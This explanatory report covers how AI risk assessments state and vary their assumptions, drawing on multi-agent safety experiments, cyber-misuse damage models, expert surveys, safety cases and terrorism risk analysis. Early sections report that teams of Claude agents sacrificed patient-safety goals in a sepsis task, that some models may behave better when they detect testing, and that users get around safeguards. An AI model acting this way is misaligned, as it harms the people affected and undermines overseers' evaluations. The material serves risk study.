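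In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching the required 27 cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The $1,000 average allowed treatment for only 14 patients, at most half the cases. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which one to give up.

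In the other job, they wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, with separate goals for avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or, in the news job, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
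| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap on news and the largest on the other job, where it dropped 59 points. Testing it only on news would have missed that drop. The effect of moving to a team depends on both the model and the task, and analysis that varies one assumption at a time misses this kind of interaction.

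Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that agents in a team left safety to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news job, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

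The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This raised the team's sepsis score by 32 points on average with the same nine agents, so a team's organisation can matter as much as its size. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

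The study covers only Claude models. The teams' lower safety scores came with lower costs, so they made a different trade-off and did not simply do worse work. The news goals were impossible to meet even separately, because only 45 of the 90 articles were genuine and any list of 50 had to contain at least 10% misinformation, twice the permitted share. Results might differ when a safe solution exists. In a third experiment, on consulting proposals, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but the gap was smaller for most other models.

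Even so, the results are a good reason to test the team of agents that a developer plans to release, and not only the model. Shanghai AI Lab found a similar limit when it studied agents that commit fraud together. It did not rate this risk green, yellow or red because a model's capability alone was not enough to assess it.

### Safeguards and outside defences

Developers choose which safeguards to run on their own service, so a table can state whether a filter is on. How often the filter fails is uncertain. Testers can measure the rate for a given set of attacks, but an adaptive adversary will look for attacks outside that set. The measured rate may also be too low if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Once a developer releases the model's weights, only the safeguards built into the model remain, and users can try to remove those.

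The outside world's defences are even harder to specify. Tse and colleagues mention checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, better cybersecurity and teaching people to recognise manipulation. An assessor can measure some of these defences, for example by the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders, but has no common scale for combining them. What other AI models can do also matters, because releasing a new model adds little risk if it offers attackers nothing they can't already get elsewhere.

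AI may strengthen attackers and defenders by different amounts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the effect of larger budgets on two security benchmarks, one offensive and one defensive. With larger budgets, agents succeeded more often on the offensive benchmark but did not meaningfully improve on the defensive one. These results show that an assessor shouldn't assume cheaper computing power helps both sides equally, though two benchmarks are too few to establish which side benefits more overall.

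### Sorting the conditions

The eight conditions fall into four kinds. A fixed choice is a value that the developer sets and can keep in place. A range has a unit and two ends that an assessor can defend. An open-ended description covers possibilities that nobody can list completely. A responsive factor changes with what the developer or assessor does. Many conditions have parts of different kinds, and publishing the weights turns several fixed choices into something less certain:

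| Condition | On the developer's own service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | Range, which the provider can measure | Range, with no central count |
| Users and their aims | Open-ended; responsive for attackers | Open-ended; responsive for attackers |
| Tools and permissions | Fixed choice for built-in tools; open-ended for customers' tools | Open-ended |
| Computing power per task | Fixed choice if capped, otherwise a range | Range |
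| Fine-tuning | Fixed choice whether to allow it; open-ended in its effects | Open-ended; responsive for attackers |
| Interacting agents | Fixed choice in the developer's product; otherwise a range for their number and open-ended for their organisation | Range for their number; open-ended for their organisation |
| Safeguards | Fixed choice whether they run; responsive failure rate | Responsive |
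| Outside defences | Responsive | Responsive |

Only fixed choices and ranges fit in a table without losing information. An assessor can write "10 million tokens" or "1 to 50 million queries a day", and another assessor can repeat the calculation with the same values.

Open-ended descriptions fit only as examples. Three types of attacker can have three columns, but a fourth type that nobody thought of has none.

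A single number for a responsive factor can be wrong even if it was accurate when measured. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks in a test, and the developer relies on that figure to allow a more dangerous tool. The tool makes the system a more attractive target, so attackers work harder, and the filter then stops only 90%. The assessor could use a separate failure rate for each decision about the tool, but would first have to know how attackers respond to that decision.

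## How do AI risk assessments set out their assumptions now?

AI developers mostly describe their assumptions in words, but some researchers have started to put them in tables. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline level, attackers get no significant help from AI. At the second, they use the best systems of October 2025, and at the third, they use an AI that reliably solves every task in two benchmarks. The estimates form a table of 27 cells, each with a range of possible losses in dollars.

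### Nine attacks

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues grade attackers on RAND's five-step scale, which runs from amateurs to the best hacking units of leading states.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected damage with 2025 AI, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect a company's payments | An amateur | Higher |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three criminals | Higher |
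| Theft and sale of login details | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Flooding a company's servers with traffic | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | A leading cyber institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a much larger electricity supplier | A leading cyber institution | Higher |
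| Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | The top unit of a leading state | Lower |

Seven of the nine scenarios thus show uplift, but this is weak evidence of how often AI helps attackers in general, because the researchers kept only combinations in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. Unfortunately, this excludes one of the main worries, which is that AI could let amateurs carry out such attacks. That risk is hard to model by multiplying a baseline, because if no amateur attacks power stations today, the baseline is zero and so is any multiple of it.

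For each scenario, the expected yearly damage is a product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps. An attacker has to get into the network, run malicious code, gain higher privileges and so on, and the attack fails if any step fails. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Experts estimate each step's probability given that the previous step succeeded, so the estimates can be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent.

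### From benchmark scores to estimates

The two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and linked every uncertain factor to one benchmark. They then asked what value each factor would have if attackers used an AI that could solve all tasks up to a given difficulty.

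Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers had to approximate to place one on this scale. The best system with published BountyBench results had found five flaws, which were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their list of 47. They added these numbers to get 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three harder ones, so the estimates describe an idealised system.

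The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For each factor and difficulty level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels, each expert had to produce 50 sets of numbers.

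Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken far too long, so for the other eight, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and asked each for estimates. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

The researchers combined the estimates by turning each expert's range into a probability distribution and using Monte Carlo sampling. Each run drew all its values from one randomly chosen expert's distributions, because an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect many more attempts. Mixing experts within a run would lose that correlation and make extreme totals look too rare.

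### One row of the table

In the ransomware scenario, criminals break into a small company through a flaw in a public web application. They copy its data, encrypt its files, and demand money both for unlocking the files and for not publishing the data. The appendix gives enough detail to rebuild the row from the most likely value of each factor:

| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | Benchmarks solved |
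|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product, per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The baseline values come from incident data and expert review, and the values in the other two columns come from the simulated experts. Damage includes the cost of recovery and the ransom, with the ransom weighted by the chance that the victim pays it. From the first column to the last, the number of groups rises 1.8-fold, attempts 1.2-fold, the chance of success 2.2-fold and damage 1.2-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 5.7-fold increase. In this row, AI has the largest effect on the chance that an attack succeeds, and a somewhat smaller effect on the number of attackers.

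Readers can check how every number was derived. The 200 attempts, for example, are a compromise between three estimates. The first assumes six people working on attacks that take about five person-days each, enough for six attempts a week. The researchers halved this because a small gang could hardly coordinate that many, which leaves about 150 a year. The second divides the reported three or four successes per person per year by a 10% chance of success, which gives 350 attempts a year for a group of ten. The third assumes that a gang needs a paid ransom every month to stay motivated, which gives 400.

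But the second and third estimates don't fit the rest of the row, where the chance of success is 6.4%. With that figure, the second method gives about 550 attempts and the third about 625, both above the upper limit of 500 that the researchers chose. Someone who trusts the historical data could argue for more than twice as many attempts and more than twice the damage. The comparison between columns would still hold if the correction raised all three by the same proportion.

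The researchers also checked the result against the criminals' incomes. At these values, a group collects $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Across everyone thought to be in this business, the total is about $600 million, compared with one estimate of $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. This agreement gives some support to the product of the factors but not to each factor separately, because twice the attempts at half the success rate would give the same total.

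The simple products are easy to follow, but they hide the uncertainty. The Monte Carlo runs give these totals instead:

| Yearly damage | AI of October 2025 | Benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $9 million | $30 million |
| Most likely value | $103 million | $196 million |
| 95th percentile | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

The most likely total is $103 million, much lower than the $258 million obtained by multiplying the most likely values together. The gap arises because the distributions are lopsided. The estimate for running malicious code, for instance, peaks at 61% but extends down to 10%, and with so many steps, at least one usually goes badly for the attacker. The paper's baseline of $102 million is a simple product, so it should be compared with the $258 million. Comparing it with the $103 million would make it look as if AI made no difference.

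The uncertainty in a single cell is also much larger than the effect the table is supposed to measure. For the AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, while moving to the more capable AI only about doubles the most likely total.

### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because only probabilities have a fixed upper limit, 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

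Their reasons are more informative than the spread. On the number of attackers, some argued that what keeps people out of the ransomware business is the need to be accepted by an established gang, rather than a lack of technical skill. At least one gang asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI doesn't help much with gaining acceptance. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The first group replied that victims are less likely to pay a gang nobody has heard of.

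Getting the victim to pay was one of the steps of an attack that the experts disagreed about most. They were asked to use an AI's score on puzzles, many of them about cryptography, to judge whether it would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some thought stolen data and better persuasion would help the attacker, while others pointed out that many companies have fixed policies on paying or bring in professional negotiators.

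The experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's should probably give a wide range. The researchers scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it.

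The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a much larger increase in the total, in places more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the two groups did not judge exactly the same benchmark tasks for the AI of 2025. Even so, replacing human experts with simulated ones can change the result more than replacing today's AI with a much better one. Eight of the nine rows use only simulated experts.

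### How can AI lower the risk?

In two scenarios, the estimated damage fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts said that the AI of 2025 would mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but elite spies could stop using a tool that made them less effective, and the simulated experts acknowledged that such attackers would limit the problem.

The method itself explains part of the fall. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

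(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline for some quantity has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 15, with a mean of 4. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes the attack slightly worse for the victim raises the most likely value to 2.5, but gives a narrower range, from 1 to 5. The mean drops to 2.7, so the estimated risk falls by a third instead of rising. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often gave ranges that were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

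They suggest using the results for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to work on first, and recommend against using the exact figures for decisions. This is sensible, but relative comparisons can also mislead. If simulated experts underestimate quantities more than probabilities, the model will rank scenarios where AI mainly adds more attacks too low relative to scenarios where it mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed. In the example above, even the direction of the change was wrong.

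In all 27 cells, the researchers assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous capabilities, as if it had no safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. They justify the first assumption by pointing out that users can still get around the safeguards of leading models, and the second by arguing that attackers probably adopt new tools faster than defenders. They also describe how to relax the first assumption, by multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Until somebody does this, the table can't show developers how much a better safeguard would reduce the damage, which is one of the main things they would want from it.

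### Bands instead of exact values

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating only orders of magnitude for the risks of general-purpose AI, which may be more honest if a single cell is uncertain by a factor of 200. Assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from harms to possible causes. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

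The framework is a response to the complaint that AI assessments often leave their critical assumptions undocumented, so nobody can verify how far a safety claim extends. A workbook with a space for each assumption makes omissions easier to spot. It also lets assessors combine different kinds of evidence. For example, to assess whether a system might get unauthorised access to sensitive information, they can use theory to list the possible attacks and tests to see which ones work.

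Multiplying two bands produces a wider one. Suppose an accident has a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and would cost between $10 million and $100 million. The expected loss is then between $1,000 and $100,000 a year. Each band spans a factor of ten, but the result spans a factor of 100, which is not much narrower than Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimate. Bands mainly keep people from treating the result as more precise than it is. They also hide small differences, so a safeguard that halved the risk would often leave it in the same band.

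Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty that bands don't solve. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators and transformers, but an AI system has no such parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways that nobody has anticipated.

### Two scenarios for 24 risks

A third design covers many more risks with far fewer assumptions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current activities but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasons between rounds.

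MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, asked the experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. Each cell is therefore a probability distribution. The highest level includes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of at least $100 billion. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe above 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, only five did, but all 24 stayed above 5%. The risk with the highest average severity, AI with dangerous capabilities, had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

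These startling figures depend a good deal on the scale. Experts who expected several types of harm had to use whichever level was highest, and the financial threshold is easier to reach than the one for deaths. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so an expert could put points on "catastrophic" for a large rise in fraud without expecting anyone to die. The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down.

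Saeri and colleagues make similar points. They describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes in the scale could push some risks across the 10% line, which they use only for comparison. An article on the survey from MIT Sloan, the university's business school, made a stronger claim in a heading that called catastrophic risks from AI far above standard tolerability thresholds. If the experts are right, that's surely true, since few industries could operate with a 5% chance of killing a million people. But the survey shows what experts believe, and part of that 5% may reflect beliefs about financial losses rather than deaths.

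The two scenarios are also much vaguer than CDC's. Neither specifies how capable AI will be in 2030, how many people will use it or which mitigations count as pragmatic. Each expert had to assume these values privately, so two who gave the same percentage may have had quite different futures in mind. MIT's *Delphi findings*, an interactive version of the results, ranks the risks by how much mitigation lowers their severity. The ranking helps readers find risks that experts think are hard to reduce, such as inequality and the centralisation of power, but governments can't use it to choose a measure because no measure has its own column.

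Readers have already had to choose between the columns. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the survey with the AI risks that companies acknowledge. It uses the business-as-usual figures on the grounds that companies' silence about many risks is consistent with a lack of mitigation. But a company can work on a risk without mentioning it, and the other column would then fit better. The comparison is still worth making, and including both columns would show whether the choice matters.

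### Harms that nobody has listed

All these tables start from a list of risks. Kaplan and Garrick added a line labelled "other" for events that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep moving events out of that line. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team would write detailed stories about possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, and the writers would start on the next story.

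Carpenter and colleagues take as their model an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers. The 2024 version describes a car bomb with radioactive material at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and gives the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but the details let insurers check which of their customers are in the affected area. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway.

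They use a standard insurance model to show why this could improve estimates. Total losses up to time *t* are

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*),

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes strike at an average rate λ per year, the expected loss per year is λ times the average loss. Take an invented catastrophe with a rate of 1 in 100 per year and an average loss of $2 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but an analyst with only ten years of records would probably estimate zero. An underwriter who has read a story about it will at least write down some positive number.

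That number could be far too high. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process also restrains exaggerated fears, because underwriters must give a probability to a specific chain of events instead of a general sense of doom. They recommend keeping storytellers and underwriters independent and having the stories include what people could have done to prevent the harm.

The level of detail creates a problem when the estimates go into a table. A bomb at exactly that corner on that morning has a probability close to zero, so the table has to give the probability of attacks roughly like it, and somebody has to decide how similar they must be. If two stories overlap, adding their expected losses counts some attacks twice. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics requires events that don't overlap, and they don't settle which details of a story matter for estimating its losses.

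The process also can't show how much risk remains in the "other" line, because even after a hundred stories, the next might be trivial or worse than all the rest. Still, a team that keeps inventing new kinds of catastrophe learns that its list was incomplete. If it invents only variations on old ones, it has some weak evidence that the list wasn't missing much.

### What do developers and regulators do?

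Murray and colleagues describe the typical safety policy of an AI developer as a set of if-then rules: if a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer adds certain safeguards. The rules contain no estimate of harm, so readers can't tell from them how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. The rules also treat each capability separately, although an attacker may need several at once.

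Some developers also plan to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry has used them since 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The developer states the deployment conditions, and the conclusion depends on them, but nothing requires the developer to vary them. A safety case for one setting is like a table with a single column. A reader can see what the developer assumed, but not how the conclusion would change if, say, customers connected a new tool.

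Feakins and colleagues instead argue that safety cases for advanced AI rely too much on tests just before release, with developers in effect claiming that a system is safe because they found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft engine rests on years of design decisions as well as tests. For AI, such decisions might include which dangerous material to leave out of the training data. Leaving it out can protect a model under more conditions than its developer could test, but not when the model has a search tool.

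Developers can also state assumptions in documents such as model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have adopted these documents unevenly. Even assessors who state their test conditions may not vary them. For example, Shanghai AI Lab's hacking test covered only one kind of attacker.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in its written requirements. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, build risk models on those scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They choose how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, as long as both are appropriate. They can give the estimate as a probability distribution,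 a matrix of likelihood and severity, or a score such as "moderate".

The code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Developers must also report to the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. This reporting rule is close to a requirement for a second column, but a developer could meet it with a few sentences. The code doesn't require a table in which somebody else could change a value and recalculate.

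### Are the numbers worth having?

Murray and colleagues' main argument for numbers is that they let experts find out exactly where they disagree, and their own workshop supports this. Most of the nine experts could have accepted the statement "AI will make ransomware worse". It became clear only when they had to estimate the number of gangs that some saw skill as the obstacle for newcomers and others saw reputation. Researchers could investigate this disagreement, for example by checking whether new gangs appear without ties to old ones. Murray and colleagues also show how they arrived at the 200 attempts per year, so a reader can find the mismatch with the success rate and correct it, which would be impossible with a rating of "high".

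A common objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. The appendix gives the most likely damage as $103,297,672, and someone will eventually quote a figure like that without its range. Using bands and rounded values reduces this danger with little drawback. Verbal ratings keep the uncertainty and make it harder to see, because two people who both say "moderate" may differ by a factor of 200 without knowing it.

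The objection to benchmarks is harder to answer, because phishing showed the largest uplift of the nine scenarios with 2025 AI, yet neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people. The simulated experts based that estimate on what they knew about AI and emails, and used the benchmark score as little more than an indicator of how advanced the AI was. Murray and colleagues accept that the proxies are imperfect, but reply that the alternative, measuring how much better people attack with AI than without it, is expensive, cannot be done for state espionage, and covers only existing systems. A table that links damage to benchmark scores can also cover systems that have not been built yet.

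Some direct measurement seems feasible for ransomware and phishing. Researchers could give volunteers with similar skills the same practice network, let half of them use AI, and compare how many get through each step. One such trial would test several cells of the table. It would also show whether the simulated experts' estimates, which fill most of the table, can be trusted in the untested cells.

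## What happens when an adversary chooses the scenario?

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. A presidential directive required such an assessment every two years to help the government decide where to spend its biodefence money. DHS adapted the probabilistic analysis that engineers use for reactors. But terrorists, unlike reactor pumps, are adaptive adversaries, meaning that they can observe how well each target is defended and choose their attack accordingly. Critics and defenders of the assessment argued for years about whether a table can represent such a choice as a fixed probability.

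### An event tree for terrorists

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever things could go differently. Analysts give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that sequence. The DHS tree ran from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and agent, to the consequences. Dozens of weapons experts supplied the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' choices. DHS used computer models to estimate the harm and reported each agent's risk as a share of the total.

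DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's committee published its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, in 2008. The committee's main objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events. It wanted the analysis to calculate the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action, rather than take it as an input.

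This matters most when the government uses the assessment to choose a defence. If experts estimate a 30% chance that terrorists will choose a certain target, the figure stays at 30% after the government fortifies that target, unless somebody asks the experts again. The committee also argued that every assumption would change after a first attack, so the old analysis would no longer apply. It recommended that DHS stop using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected the problems.

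In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagine experts using the DHS method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another small probability to planes as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have produced a tiny number, so the risk would have looked insignificant.

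That argument is weaker than it seems, because any detailed scenario has a small probability, and an event tree adds up a great many of them. The problem is how the experts would have spread the probability across scenarios. Suppose, using invented numbers, that terrorists have ten possible targets and ten methods, and that experts give each target and each method a 10% chance. Each of the 100 combinations then has a 1% probability. But if terrorists know that one combination would do far more damage than the rest, they will choose it nearly every time.

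### Had the experts already allowed for this?

In a technical review of a draft of the report, DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before estimating probabilities, so those estimates already reflected the terrorists' intelligence. One committee member had accepted at a meeting that analysts could do this.

DHS also criticised the models that the committee wanted it to use instead, because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm. The US government had spent a decade building models of such attacks and still couldn't always predict the consequences. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody had. Finally, DHS pointed out that a simpler decision analysis, which it had run alongside the event tree, confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities.

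The agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence, since both came from the same department and could share mistakes. The point about what terrorists know is much stronger, and it applies to any model in which attackers always pick the most harmful option.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, also defended the use of probabilities. They agreed that terrorists may adapt to defences and called this a major challenge, but doubted that any single method could meet it. In their view, every probability depends on what the assessor knows, and terrorism is no different in this respect from a storm or a reactor accident. They therefore accepted a simple product as a first measure of risk:

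risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences if it does.

Neither side was neutral. Steven Bennett managed the DHS assessment. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, and Gerald Brown, a member, had each helped to develop one of the alternatives the committee recommended. A later committee was also critical. Its 2010 report, quoted in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, found no DHS method for analysing terrorism risk that was yet adequate for the department's decisions.

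### What the attackers find out first

Brown and the risk analyst Tony Cox then replied to Ezell and colleagues in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They start with attackers who can read the defender's assessment. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attackers avoid the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult. They choose the middle one, so the experts' top two attacks never happen.

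Other attackers may know very little and try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. Their choices would then match the experts' ranking even if the experts had ranked the scenarios at random.

A government can keep its assessment secret, but attackers can also do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, everybody agrees at first that attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. The attackers can carry out only one attack and care only about whether it succeeds.

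On these numbers, the attackers should choose B. A conventional analysis therefore gives B a probability of 100% and recommends protecting heavily against it. But suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether B would work. They will choose B the 60% of the time that it would, and fall back on A the other 40%. If they can find out about both attacks, they will give up when neither would work. Brown and Cox supply the attack probabilities, and the expected deaths follow from their other numbers:

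| What the attackers can find out | Chance of A | Chance of B | Expected deaths, heavy protection against B | Expected deaths, partial protection against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attackers choose A if both attacks would work.

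Heavy protection against B is better in the first row and worse in the other two. The 30% and 60% are correct given what everyone knew at the start, so the experts need not have made a mistake. But those are the wrong numbers for predicting the attack, because the attackers will act on what they know later.

Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means protecting partly against both. This adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attackers have learned nothing.

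By their own numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% when attackers can research both attacks. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack now succeeds. These numbers don't support their claim that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, which they base on some attackers giving up.

Ezell objected that analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show whether the proposed methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They add that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. That is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the simple product misleads in practice.

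The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers might learn. A defender who considers only the first two rows of the table possible could give each a probability, and should protect heavily against B if the chance that the attackers can learn nothing useful is above 37.5%. Experts still supply the probabilities, but they now estimate what the attackers know, and the attackers' choice follows from that. DHS let its analysts do this step in their heads. Writing it down seems clearly better, because nobody can tell from "40%" alone what research the analyst had in mind.

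### Records that point the wrong way

Past attacks can also mislead a defender who doesn't know who carried them out. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

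Both groups of attackers succeed more often with B than with A. The overall success rate for A is high only because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks. The defender sees only the last row, where A is about four times as likely to succeed, so improving the defences against A looks like the best choice. If the new defences drive everyone to B, and each group's success rate with B stays the same, about 1,029 of the same 2,111 attacks would succeed instead of 615.

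The example doesn't explain why elite attackers used A so often when B worked better for them. Perhaps A did more damage, so driving them to B could still reduce the total harm. The 91% also comes from just 11 attacks. Still, a defender who has only overall success rates can't predict what will happen when attackers switch.

### Two routes to misuse

The same problem arises in a smaller example with invented numbers. An adversary can misuse a system by two routes, one causing harm of 100 and the other 60. The defender can protect only one route, and protection cuts the harm on that route to 10.

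Experts estimate that attackers take the first route with a probability of 0.8 and the second with 0.2. Without protection, the expected harm is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. If these probabilities stayed the same, protecting the first route would reduce the expected harm to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. But attackers who see the protection and want to do as much harm as possible will take the second route, and the harm will be 60. The protection is still worth having, since the same attackers would otherwise have done harm of 100, but it reduces harm by 40 rather than the 72 calculated with fixed probabilities.

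The defender can do better by choosing at random which route to protect and hiding the choice. Write *q* for the probability of protecting the first route. The expected harm is then

- on the first route, 10*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 − 90*q*
- on the second route, 60*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 50*q*.

If the expected harm were higher on one route, attackers would take that route, so the defender makes the two equal. This gives *q* = 9/14, or about 64%, and an expected harm of about 42 on both routes. Attackers gain nothing from knowing *q*. Undercover marshals on passenger flights work similarly, because a hijacker can't tell which flights have one.

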